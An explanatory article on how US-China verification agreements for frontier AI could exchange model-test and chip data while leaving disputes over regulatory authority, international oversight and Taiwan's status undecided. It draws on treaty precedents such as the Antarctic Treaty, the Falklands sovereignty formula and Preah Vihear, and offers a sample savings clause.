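# International AI verification agreements that leave disputed authority undecided

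## What does it mean to verify AI rules without conceding authority?

In an international AI verification agreement, governments or the companies that build AI give each other evidence that they are keeping agreed rules. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. The parties may all want this evidence and still disagree about who has the right to regulate, inspect or judge AI development.

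Suppose that an American company and a Chinese company each release a frontier model in the same month. Each government would like to know whether the other country's company tested its model before release for the ability to help someone design a pathogen. Each might well answer if the other did, but neither accepts that the other may demand an answer, because accepting that would let a foreign regulator into its industry. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that both governments expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That is close to this example, though exchanging practices is a much smaller step than answering a question about a particular model.

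### The basic terms

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreed rule. Published definitions differ mainly in wording. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, include any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". Both definitions involve two parties, a rule and some evidence, but neither party has to have authority over the other, so a government can verify another's conduct without being its regulator.

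Some verification does not need permission. Harack and colleagues call it unilateral when a state relies on satellites or intelligence work, and cooperative when the state under scrutiny takes an active part. They judge unilateral methods to be of limited use for learning what computations a rival carries out. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether a company ran a pathogen test in March. So Washington and Beijing need each other's help, and when one side asks for it, the other will wonder what it concedes by helping.

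The test in the example is an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator is the outside person or body that runs or checks one. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run models, and compute reporting means declaring who holds AI chips, where they are or how much computation they have done. Under staged access, a party widens or narrows access to its models, staff, records or sites in agreed steps when stated conditions are met. Each side in the example might begin by sharing only a list of the tests its company ran. After two exchanges without a leak, it might add summaries of the results, and only much later let the other side's specialists question the people who ran the tests.

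A non-recognition device is any wording, form or procedure that lets a party cooperate without accepting another party's claim. One example is a technical arrangement, a working-level text on practical procedures that the parties usually write to avoid treaty status or political recognition. Another is a savings clause, under which an agreement leaves stated legal positions unchanged. The choice of who signs can also be such a device. Diplomats developed most of these devices in other fields, and their application to frontier AI between states is largely an analogy so far.

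### Four disputes about authority

Disputed authority is a claimed right to regulate, inspect, represent or judge that another party does not accept. People discussing AI agreements easily confuse four disputes of this kind, and wording that is harmless in one can be damaging in another.

The most public of them concerns whether an international body may supervise AI at all. On November 23, 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The US government had already refused. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China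 takes the other side, at least in general terms. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in 2025 that China supports a central role for the UN, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In the same report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, described a smaller role, in which the UN would provide platforms for cooperation and regulation would stay in sovereign jurisdictions. Suppose the two governments in the example agreed that a UN panel "shall supervise" their exchange of test results. By signing, Washington would concede that testing before release is a proper subject of international supervision. If the two agreed only to send the panel a copy of the results, Washington would concede much less.

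One state's rules can reach activity in another without involving an international body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several such claims by the United States. Its export controls restrict where advanced chips may go, though buyers evade them by re-exporting through third countries. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when foreigners trained large models on their machines. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and adds duties above a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer). China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer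 to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, and regulators can then examine training data and algorithms. On that reading, a foreign developer with Chinese users could face questions about training it did at home.

The regulating state argues in each case that a chip, a customer or a market brings the activity under its jurisdiction. The other state replies that it alone has authority over data centres on its territory. This dispute is sharpest over a proposal for chips that slow down or stop unless some authority keeps renewing a digital licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges the main objection to be political, since whoever could withhold the licence would have leverage that many states will find unacceptable. Careless wording can also concede authority, though less obviously. A government that agreed to declare its chips "as US export regulations require" would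 concede that those regulations are binding within its borders, even if it would willingly have sent the same figures under a neutral heading.

Taiwan raises a different problem, about who counts as a state. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as part of its territory. The government in Taipei rejects the claim, and most other governments, including that of the United States, deal with Taipei without formal diplomatic relations. AI negotiators can't easily avoid the dispute because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. If an agreement listed Taiwan among its "states parties", the governments that signed it would be treating Taiwan as a state, and Beijing would not sign. Letting Beijing report Taiwan's chips along with its own would mean treating the island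 as a Chinese province, which would give Taipei good reason to withhold the figures, even though they could be the same under either arrangement.

A government and its own companies may also disagree about whether it can compel them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large American AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord commits them "regardless of whether this is required", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. An AI text therefore already contains a non-recognition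 device, though it operates between a government and companies rather than between states. It lets the companies make commitments without admitting that the government could have ordered them to, while leaving that possibility open to the government.

If Washington promised Beijing that it "shall ensure" that American developers run a certain test, it would be claiming a domestic power that the accord leaves undecided. It would also breach the accord if Congress or a court denied it that power. Saying that testing "remains voluntary for companies" would instead give the companies an argument against any later law. Beijing has more power over its developers, but its existing rules are also limited. Zhao notes that China's newest safety framework, which recommends that developers validate safety during training, is only guidance, and that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing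 role inside a lab.

### What is done, who does it and by what right

An agreement can deal separately with what is done, who does it and by what right. In the example, the required action might be for each side to send the other a summary of its company's pre-release pathogen tests within ten days of the company releasing a model above an agreed size. The agreement has to specify which tests count, which version of the model they apply to, and how the recipient can tell that the company tested the same model it released. Scher and Thiergart list that last point among the main difficulties of checking evaluations, along with keeping the process secure for both parties and making the tests effective. These terms can be hard to negotiate, but they don't require either side to take a position on sovereignty.

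The company could run the test and its own government could pass on the summary, or an outside evaluator could do both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows for either arrangement. The party that must show compliance may be a company or a government, and the party that checks may be a government body or a third party.

The two governments can exchange summaries on the tenth day even if they disagree about what gives the recipient the right to have them. The recipient's own law might apply to the company, an international body might have given the recipient a mandate, or the sender might simply have chosen to share. The governments write down the procedure and the offices, and either don't mention the right or state expressly that they are leaving it undecided.

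Maintaining this separation takes care, because decisions about procedure and personnel can imply a view about rights. If the summary goes to the office that enforces export controls, it begins to look like a regulatory filing, so a technical institute would be a safer recipient. Penalties for refusing to answer are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation. Either approach makes sense for detecting cheating. But if refusing to answer is itself a breach, the other side has gained something very close to a right to demand the answer, regardless of the preamble. Parties who want to leave that right undecided would need a milder consequence, such as letting the other side withhold its own next summary.

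It also helps to separate findings, which are a verifier's statements of fact, from rulings that someone broke the law or the agreement. A government can accept a finding such as "The summary lists no pathogen test" without accepting the verifier's authority to judge it. Baker and colleagues point to a partial precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. The precedent is partial because the agency works under authority its members have granted.

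### Why parties leave the right open

One reason to leave disputed authority undecided is that AI developers replace their models within months, while the dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that mutually binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. The exchange does not depend on trust. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese assurance that a company was testing for some risk, but Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about it.

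Domestic politics has the same effect. An administration that has told voters it rejects global governance cannot easily join an inspectorate, but it can send specialists to a meeting. The US government was already making roughly this distinction in mid-2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that it opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks, while a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues.

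A government that gives up a claim in a text about test summaries also weakens its bargaining position, because it cannot trade that claim for something later. Sheehan warns against letting China offer more safety work in return for looser American chip controls. If the parties leave the lawfulness of those controls out of the text, neither has to defend or accept them in order to talk about pathogens.

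One drawback of this arrangement is that a party with no duty to answer can stop answering. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents the ability to leave as partly a strength. Signatories' views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, so they will probably prefer agreements they can leave, and a state that has kept too little sovereignty is more likely to cheat. This argument seems persuasive for an exchange of test summaries, where the other side loses some information if a partner leaves. It is less reassuring for an agreement to halt large training runs, where a partner might leave and race ahead.

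The basic worry is that cooperation will later be read as consent. A government that has answered ten requests starts to look obliged to answer the eleventh. Kratsios expressed this fear in general terms in September 2026, when he told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", as Anews' *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise expects resistance from actors who see verification as overly intrusive governance of their domestic affairs. The fear is reasonable, because the White House accord openly describes voluntary steps as possible future law, and a company that has worked with an outside auditor for three years will find it harder to argue that a statutory auditor is unworkable.

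### How far the AI literature has dealt with this

Researchers have written a great deal about what to check and how, but relatively little about who has the right to check it. Baker and colleagues say they examine verification protocols, not the organisations that should carry them out. Harack and colleagues say more about who does the checking and discuss whether an international institution is desirable, but they state that their focus on verification leaves many other political dimensions underexplored or omitted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would confirm the notice before granting access. The Board calls this system technologically feasible but places the political challenges beyond its scope. Washington and the UN are arguing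 over that choice between national governments and an international body.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI through its hardware. It divides an agreement into rules, an institution that enforces the rules and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms, but it assesses only the mechanisms and leaves sovereignty aside. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Four would have some authority approve training runs in advance, which assumes that the parties can agree on that authority.

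Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. If the two governments accepted it, much of their dispute about authority would be over. Less attention has gone to the more modest case, in which they want the test results but accept no such coalition. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, come close to this case when they discuss how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. They conclude that finding practical arrangements both countries can accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

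## What wording lets parties cooperate and keep their claims?

Diplomats have for decades written practical agreements that leave competing claims unsettled, mostly claims to land and sea. The most complete model is *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), in the United Nations Treaty Series. Seven of the twelve governments that signed it claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but each held that it could make one later. All twelve wanted to keep weapons out and let scientists work.

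### How Article IV preserves claims

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, nothing in the treaty counts as renouncing a territorial claim that a government has already made, which satisfied the seven claimants. The article also protects "any basis of claim", including the activities of a government's nationals. This suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which had made no official claims but whose citizens had explored Antarctica. Similar wording for AI would cover both a government that already regulates foreign developers and one that has only said it might.

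The article also leaves unchanged each party's position on whether to recognise the others' claims. Chile could sign alongside Britain without accepting any British title. Similarly, Beijing could exchange chip figures with Washington without accepting that American export rules apply to Chinese data centres.

It is harder to stop a party's conduct from affecting legal claims than to stop its signature from doing so. Suppose Argentina builds a weather station on Antarctic land that Britain also claims. Britain would normally have to protest, because its silence might later look like acceptance. Oxman (1993), in *International Maritime Boundaries*, describes governments as under constant pressure to take provocative steps that reinforce their claims, and thinks that lawyers trained in the effects of possession and past conduct may add to that pressure. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes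 much of the reason for such steps. No act while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", so neither the station nor Britain's silence affects either country's claim, and Britain does not need to protest. An AI verification agreement needs this protection more than any other, because the main fear is that a state that has answered ten requests will seem obliged to answer the eleventh.

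Finally, no party may make a new claim, or enlarge an old one, while the treaty is in force. This is a real concession, and it favours states with an early record, because what they did before the treaty still counts as evidence and latecomers can't build a record of their own. In an AI agreement, Washington would have to promise not to extend its export controls, and Beijing not to widen its rules on generative AI, for as long as they exchanged test summaries. Neither government seems likely to agree to that, but the rest of the article works without it.

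### How observers inspect land that nobody agrees on

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets the original signatories, and later parties that carry out substantial research on the continent, appoint their own nationals as observers to carry out inspections. Observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area. They may inspect all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. Parties also declare their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance, so observers can compare what a government reported with what is there.

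An American observer can visit an Argentine station on land that Britain claims without asking either government for permission. Both governments agreed to such visits when they joined the Antarctic Treaty, and neither had to do so as the owner of the land.

Suppose this observer injures someone while driving to the station. Argentina and Britain might each say its own courts should hear the case. Article VIII avoids the question by making observers subject only to their own state's jurisdiction for what they do in Antarctica while carrying out their functions. The same rule covers exchanged scientists and accompanying staff. For everyone else, such as a mechanic at the station, the parties keep their existing positions on jurisdiction and must consult immediately if a dispute comes up.

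Observers' reports go to the governments that take part in the treaty's regular meetings, and those governments decide how to respond. The treaty creates no inspectorate that could rule on a violation, and a dispute about its meaning goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents.

Antarctica is a limited precedent for AI here, because the parties there disagreed about ownership but agreed about inspection. Nobody disputes that a data centre in Virginia is in the United States, but governments disagree about whether a foreign inspector may enter it. A text that granted complete freedom of access would settle that disagreement in the inspector's favour, whatever its savings clause said. The jurisdiction rule would also fit AI poorly, since Washington would be unlikely to accept that a Chinese evaluator who copied a model during a visit answered only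 to Chinese courts. An AI agreement could more easily borrow the advance declarations and the practice of sending reports to governments instead of a judge.

### Provisional arrangements at sea

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states have rights over fish and seabed resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and neighbours' zones often overlap. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Report on the Obligations of States under Articles 74(3) and 83(3)* (2016) put the number of overlaps without a settled boundary at roughly 200. Until the boundary is settled, the states concerned must "make every effort" to agree "provisional arrangements of a practical nature", which are "without prejudice to the final delimitation". Article 74(3) sets this duty for economic zones, and Article 83(3) repeats it for the continental shelf.

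BIICL reads this as a duty to negotiate in good faith, but not to reach an arrangement. If the states do reach one, their activities under it create no acquired rights to the area. In later boundary talks, they need not take the arrangement into account and may argue for a line inconsistent with it. They can give up these protections only by saying so expressly.

The most useful precedent for AI is a 1978 agreement between Norway and the Soviet Union on fishing in a disputed part of the Barents Sea. A joint commission set the catch limits and quotas. Each government policed only its own vessels and the foreign vessels it had licensed to fish from its quota. A Norwegian patrol could therefore leave a Soviet trawler alone without conceding that the water was Soviet. Oxman lists this kind of mutual restraint, in which states refrain from exercising jurisdiction over each other's nationals, among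 the basic ways to avoid confrontation over overlapping claims. Under a similar AI agreement, each government would collect information from its own developers and pass it on, and neither would question the other's companies directly.

Such an arrangement protects claims only on the subject it covers. BIICL notes that a fisheries deal doesn't cover seabed drilling, which remains subject to the general duty in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea not to jeopardise a final settlement. No such duty applies to AI. A state that withdraws from a maritime arrangement must still try in good faith to negotiate another, but the United States and China could let an exchange of test summaries lapse and owe each other nothing further.

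### Undefined terms and separate statements in Berlin

After the Second World War, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union held joint rights in Berlin, and by 1971 they disagreed about what those rights covered. Their *Quadripartite Agreement* (1971), in the United Nations Treaty Series, settled how people and goods would reach the western sectors through East Germany. The four governments acted "without prejudice to their legal positions". The general provisions refer only to "the relevant area", without naming Berlin. Deutschlandmuseum's *Four-Power Agreement on Berlin Badge* (1971) explains that the Western powers took the phrase to mean the whole city and the Soviets took it to mean only West Berlin.

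The agreement left the details of transit to "the competent German authorities". This wording let East and West German officials negotiate with each other without the three Western powers having to say what kind of government East Germany had.

The four powers also made many of their commitments in separate communications. The Western governments told Moscow that they had authorised West Germany to provide consular services for West Berliners, and Moscow told them that it "will raise no objection" to those services. West Berliners received the same help whether or not the Western powers were entitled to authorise it, and the Soviet Union had never said that they were. West Berliners who wanted Soviet visas showed a passport stamped as issued in accordance with the agreement, so Soviet officials could accept it under a text Moscow had signed. In an AI arrangement, Washington might write that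 it was sending chip figures under its own law, while Beijing wrote that it had received them as a voluntary contribution.

The inspection rules were much more exact than the language about status, and a guard could apply them without knowing what "the relevant area" meant. For sealed lorries and railway wagons, guards could check only the seals and the accompanying documents. For open trucks, they could normally check only the documents, but could examine the load if they had sufficient reason to suspect that it included, for example, people who had boarded along the route. Passengers on through trains and buses only had to identify themselves.

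The wording did have a drawback. Only the English, French and Russian texts were authentic, and according to Deutschlandmuseum the two German states used translations that did not always match. The East German version reduced the "ties" between West Berlin and West Germany to "connections". AI negotiators could be just as vague about status, but the operational terms would have to be precise. If the English and Chinese texts differed on which models count as large enough to report, the parties would not know what they owed each other.

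### A formula that negotiators can reuse

Britain and Argentina both claim the Falkland Islands and fought a war over them in 1982. When they restored consular relations seven years later, they began with a formula on sovereignty. Under their *Joint Statement of 19 October 1989* (1989), nothing in the meeting or in "any similar subsequent meetings" counts as a change in either government's position, or as recognition of or support for either position. The statement also bars anyone from affirming, supporting or denying a claim on the basis of acts, by the two governments or by third parties, that carry out what was agreed at the meetings.

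This formula improves on the Antarctic wording in two ways that matter for AI. It protects the talks themselves, so officials can explore an idea without conceding anything if it fails. It also covers third parties, which would matter even more in AI, where companies and outside evaluators would do most of the verification work.

The governments could also reuse the formula without renegotiating it. In February 1990 they set up an "interim reciprocal information and consultation system" for movements of their armed forces in the South West Atlantic "under the terms of the formula on sovereignty", according to the extracts in PA-X, a database of peace agreements. Annexes to the British and Argentine governments' *Joint Statement of 15 February 1990* (1990) covered the reporting system and safety rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other. Two recent enemies were reporting military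 movements to each other in waters that both claimed, which is closer to AI reporting than most precedents from the law of the sea. Their *Joint Declaration on Cooperation over Offshore Activities in the South West Atlantic* repeated the formula for oil and gas.

The formula did not stop either government from taking new steps outside what they had agreed. On the day of the 1989 statement, the British delegation announced that Britain would extend the territorial sea around the islands from three to twelve nautical miles. The extension did not carry out anything agreed at the meeting, so the formula did not cover it. The United States could likewise tighten export controls on the day it signed a reporting arrangement with such a clause. The formula did not keep the cooperation going either. Argentina denounced the 1995 declaration on hydrocarbons in 2007, according to *Entendimientos bilaterales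 provisorios*, the Argentine Foreign Ministry's list of provisional understandings with Britain.

### Names, footnotes and signatures

All these clauses assume that the parties can agree on who signs, and signing may itself be a concession. Oxman points out that by concluding a maritime boundary agreement, a state may imply that the other party has the right to act for the land behind the coast. East Germany, which many Western states did not recognise until the early 1970s, may have sought such agreements partly for that reason. If Washington signed a chip-reporting agreement with Taipei in the form it uses for states, a savings clause might not reassure Beijing.

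One solution is a neutral name with an explanatory footnote. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, which Serbia does not accept. A 2012 agreement, which PA-X reproduces as *Regional representation*, made "Kosovo*" the only name for use in regional cooperation. The asterisk marks a footnote that begins, "This designation is without prejudice to positions on status". It then cites a Security Council resolution on which Serbia relies and an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on which Kosovo relies. The agreement also encourages meeting hosts to avoid displaying national symbols other than their own and the EU's. PA-X's *Regional Representation (Technical Dialogue Agreement)* (2012) lists the agreement as unsigned and interim, and lists an EU official as chair.

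The footnote does not make the whole text neutral. Kosovo gained the right to speak for itself at regional meetings and to sign new agreements. An EU account published by the Austrian Parliament explains that the UN mission in Kosovo had previously signed on Kosovo's behalf. Serbia kept its position on status but accepted a large practical change. The formula also had an effect outside the negotiations. The Regional Cooperation Council (2013), a body for cooperation in south-eastern Europe, amended its statute that year to reflect it.

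Taiwan takes part in international bodies under several names. It competes in the Olympics and attends Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meetings as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing can read the name as placing the island within China, while Taipei can treat it as a condition of attending. In the World Trade Organization, Taiwan is a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood. Fisheries law has a similar category. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 extends to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas", and Taiwan belongs to the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission as a fishing entity.

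A category like "fishing entity" is probably the better model for AI because it describes what the participant does. Negotiators could define a "reporting entity" as any authority that collects production figures from chip factories in a listed area. Taipei could then report for the factories it supervises without calling itself a state or a province. The parties would still have to agree on the name printed beside the figures and on whether the entity could vote.

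Signing under the wrong name can cause disputes decades later. The government in Taipei signed the law of treaties convention in 1970 in the name of "China". When the People's Republic joined in 1997, it declared that signature "illegal and therefore null and void", according to the list of declarations in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

### Declarations, precedents, dates and legal form

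A government that can't get a clause into the shared text can still make its own declaration. Algeria declared that joining the same convention did not "in any way mean recognition of Israel". Kuwait added that no treaty relations would arise between it and Israel. Argentina declared that applying the convention to disputed territory could not imply any change in a state's position. States still make such declarations. According to the United Nations, when Chile ratified the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, it recorded its understanding that the agreement does not affect coastal states' sovereign rights. The agreement entered into force in January 2026, according to OceanExpert.

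A unilateral declaration states one government's position, and other governments may reply. Guatemala reserved its claim to Belize when it signed the convention, and Britain replied that Guatemala had no valid claim. Israel objected that Morocco's declaration was a political pronouncement made in the wrong place, and promised "complete reciprocity". These exchanges did little harm in a convention with more than a hundred parties. Kuwait's wording, which denies treaty relations with another party, would defeat an exchange of test results because the two participants would not owe each other any results.

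A no-precedent clause limits what an agreement implies for outsiders and later cases. In 2008 the Security Council allowed foreign navies to enter Somali waters to fight piracy. Governments with long coastlines worried about the precedent, so Resolution 1816 limits the permission to Somalia and adds that it "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law". The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran has a comparable disclaimer. Negotiators can also protect their positions while a text is still in draft. A United Nations (2019) draft of the biodiversity agreement carried a notice that its content was "without prejudice to the position of any delegation". In AI, a no-precedent clause could reassure a developer that accepting one foreign evaluator did not oblige it to accept others. People could still cite the visit as proof that such visits are practicable.

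An agreement with an expiry date continues only if the parties decide to renew it. The Barents Sea agreement ran for one year at a time, and Norway and its neighbour renewed it until a boundary treaty replaced it in 2011. Other provisional arrangements last much longer. BIICL cites a 45-year arrangement between Nigeria and São Tomé e Príncipe, and suggests that oil companies may need that much security for their investments. A treaty between Australia and Timor-Leste also barred both countries from taking their boundary to a court for a planned 50 years. That is a large concession in an arrangement that is supposed to leave claims intact. Yearly renewal looks more suitable for AI, because a definition of a frontier model could be out of date within months.

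An expiry date may also suggest that a right expires with the agreement, so any arrangement with an expiry date needs a paragraph saying that its end does not in itself extinguish either party's rights. In 1973 Britain and Iceland settled a fishing dispute for two years, "without prejudice to the legal position or rights of either Government", according to the note published by Althingi, Iceland's parliament. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, gave Parliament the same assurance (Hansard, 1973). But the two-year term could be read as Britain's agreement that its trawlers would leave in the third year. The following year, a judge at the International Court of Justice put questions to the British government. In correspondence published by the Court, Britain replied that it had never meant a "phase out" agreement, and that it had wanted one paragraph of the note to make clear that ending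 the agreement "would not in itself extinguish whatever rights either Government had at that time".

Governments can also choose a text that is not legally binding. They usually call it an "arrangement", call themselves "participants", and write "will" instead of "shall". BIICL warns that neither title nor form is decisive, because a court would look at the wording and the circumstances, and an apparently informal document may contain binding commitments. A non-binding text helps a government that rejects any legal duty to report. It is less useful for avoiding implied recognition, because people may draw conclusions from a public signature whether or not it created a duty.

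### Which device suits which dispute

Almost all the examples below are analogies from other fields. The exception is the voluntary accord between the White House and American AI companies, which already separates what the companies will do from the question of whether anyone could require it.

| Device | International supervision of AI | One state's rules reaching into another | Who counts as a state | A government's power over its companies |
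|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings clause for existing positions | Useful when a state sends data to a UN body | Useful; the same figures can go under a neutral heading | Only with an agreed name | Already present in similar form in the White House accord |
| Clause that conduct proves nothing | Useful against drift from habit to duty | Useful for repeated requests | Useful for repeated meetings | Useful if it covers companies' conduct |
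| Each side deals only with its own companies | Useful; needs no supervisor | The closest fit | Poor; someone must decide whose company TSMC is | Poor; assumes the government can obtain the data |
| Undefined terms and separate statements | Useful | Useful | Useful | Risky; a domestic court may have to define the terms |
| Neutral name or footnote | Little use | Little use | The closest fit | Little use |
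| Unilateral declaration | A fallback | A fallback | A fallback, and likely to draw a reply | Companies could publish their own |
| No-precedent clause | Useful | Useful | Some use | Weak; a legislature can still act |
| Short expiry date | Useful | Useful | Little use | Useful while a law is pending |
| Non-binding form | Useful | Useful | Weak; the signature remains | Already present in the White House accord |

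The Taiwan dispute needs wording that the other disputes don't. The most natural solution to the dispute over foreign rules is for each government to report only on its own companies, but this makes the Taiwan dispute worse because the parties must first say which government is TSMC's. An agreement that includes Taiwanese chip production would therefore have to settle how to name its participants before it sets reporting rules.

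### A sample savings clause

The following illustrative clause is for a non-binding arrangement on reporting model tests and chips. It does not come from any existing text on AI.

> Nothing in this arrangement, and no report, reply, visit or refusal under it, changes any participant's position on who may regulate, inspect, represent or judge the activities concerned. None of these counts as recognition of another participant's position, or as a basis for asserting, supporting or denying one. This applies to present and future positions, and to the conduct of companies and evaluators as well as governments. Names and headings only identify what is reported. Participants will still send the reports described in paragraph 3. After the arrangement ends, this clause still covers conduct that took place under it.

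- "No report, reply, visit or refusal" extends the protection from the text to what people do under it. Refusals are on the list so that nobody can cite one declined question as proof that a government had no right to ask. The other side could still withhold its own next report if the arrangement allowed that.
- "Regulate, inspect, represent or judge" names each kind of authority in dispute. A clause that mentioned only jurisdiction might not cover the question of who speaks for Taiwan.
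- "Recognition of another participant's position" follows the Argentine-British formula. It lets Washington accept a Chinese report without accepting the Chinese law under which Beijing collected it.
- "Asserting, supporting or denying" works in both directions. If American companies answered Chinese questions for three years, Beijing could not cite the answers as proof of its authority. If Beijing agreed to receive summaries through a technical institute, Washington could not cite that as proof that Chinese regulators had no authority.
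- "Present and future positions" borrows from an agreement in the University of Oregon's treaty database, which protects states' "present and future claims or legal views" on the law of the sea. AI law is still changing quickly in both countries. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the sample does not forbid new claims, so either government could pass a stricter law the next day.
- "Companies and evaluators" adapts the reference to third parties in the 1989 statement. A developer would not itself be a participant, however, and might need the same sentence in its contract with the evaluator.
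- "Names and headings" stops anyone from treating a label in a spreadsheet as a statement about status. The participants would still have to choose the label.
- "Will still send the reports" prevents a participant from using the clause as an excuse for silence. A government may go on denying that anyone has a right to its figures, but it has said that it will send them. "Will" suits a non-binding text, and a treaty would have "shall".
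- "After the arrangement ends" follows the agreement between Britain and Iceland, which also dealt with what its ending would mean for each side's rights. A government that stopped reporting in the third year would not find the first two years' reports turned into evidence against it.

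## Do these clauses protect claims in law?

A well-drafted savings clause probably protects the claims of the governments that accept it against one another. The International Court of Justice has given weight to such wording, and has ruled against a government that could have recorded a reservation but did not. A clause is much weaker against anyone who has not accepted it, and it does little for a company that opens its models to an evaluator.

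The cases below concern land or sea boundaries, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The Court might never hear an AI dispute between the United States and China, since neither country accepts its general jurisdiction. But foreign ministry lawyers use the same rules to decide what their governments can safely sign.

### How cooperation can weaken a claim

Acquiescence is consent that others infer from silence. The International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation* (2021) describes it as "tacit recognition manifested by unilateral conduct which the other party may interpret as consent". Silence counts only if the other state's conduct called for a response, and judges consider how consistently that state maintained its position and for how long. Suppose China announced every year that its regulators had authority over any developer with Chinese users. If the United States never objected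 and American companies kept answering the regulators' questions, China might eventually argue that the United States had accepted the claim. With a savings clause, the United States would not have to protest questions asked under the arrangement, but it would still have to protest a new Chinese law that made the same claim outside it.

Estoppel prevents a state from abandoning a position on which another state has relied. If an agreement contained a savings clause, China could hardly claim that it had relied on US acceptance of Chinese authority. It could still rely on practical promises. If the United States promised to send test summaries for two years, and China postponed its own testing rule as a result, the clause would not justify the United States stopping after one year.

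Later practice can also change how people read a treaty. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on the treaty's meaning. The United States has not ratified the convention, but the Court treats its rules of interpretation as customary law. If a treaty requires a report on each "new model" and both governments report retrained versions for three years, their practice would be good evidence that the term includes retrained versions. Negotiators should want to keep this use of practice because it fills gaps they did not foresee. The savings clause only has to rule out the further inference that three years of reports prove a right to demand them. Even then, the parties could later agree to drop the clause, and very clear practice might be evidence that they had.

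### Silence over a map

In 1904 France, which then conducted Cambodia's foreign relations, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that the border in the Dangrek mountains would follow the watershed. A joint commission was to fix the exact line. Siam lacked the means to make maps and asked French officers to do it. One of the eleven maps they finished in 1907 put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the temple was on its side of the true watershed.

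In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the International Court of Justice accepted part of Thailand's case. The map had no binding force at first, because the joint commission had stopped work before the map existed and had never approved it. But Siam's interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked France for the maps and asked for fifteen more copies of each. In 1930, when he was no longer minister, he visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag, and Siam did not protest. A Siamese survey in 1934–35 found that the map departed from the watershed, yet the government's survey department still showed the temple in Cambodia on a map of 1937. In 1947 Thailand complained to a conciliation commission about several other parts of the frontier, but it did not question the map until 1958.

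The Court held that Thailand had accepted the map by its conduct, applying the maxim that someone who stays silent when they could and should have spoken seems to consent. It added that Thailand could no longer deny its acceptance in any case, because it had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years and France and Cambodia had relied on that acceptance. Thailand had stationed keepers and police at the temple, but this did not change the result.

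This case shows that even technical documents can put legal claims at risk. Survey officers drew the line and no government signed the map, but it still determined who owned the temple. A shared chip inventory with a column headed "facilities subject to US export rules" could cause a similar problem if Beijing filled it in for years without comment.
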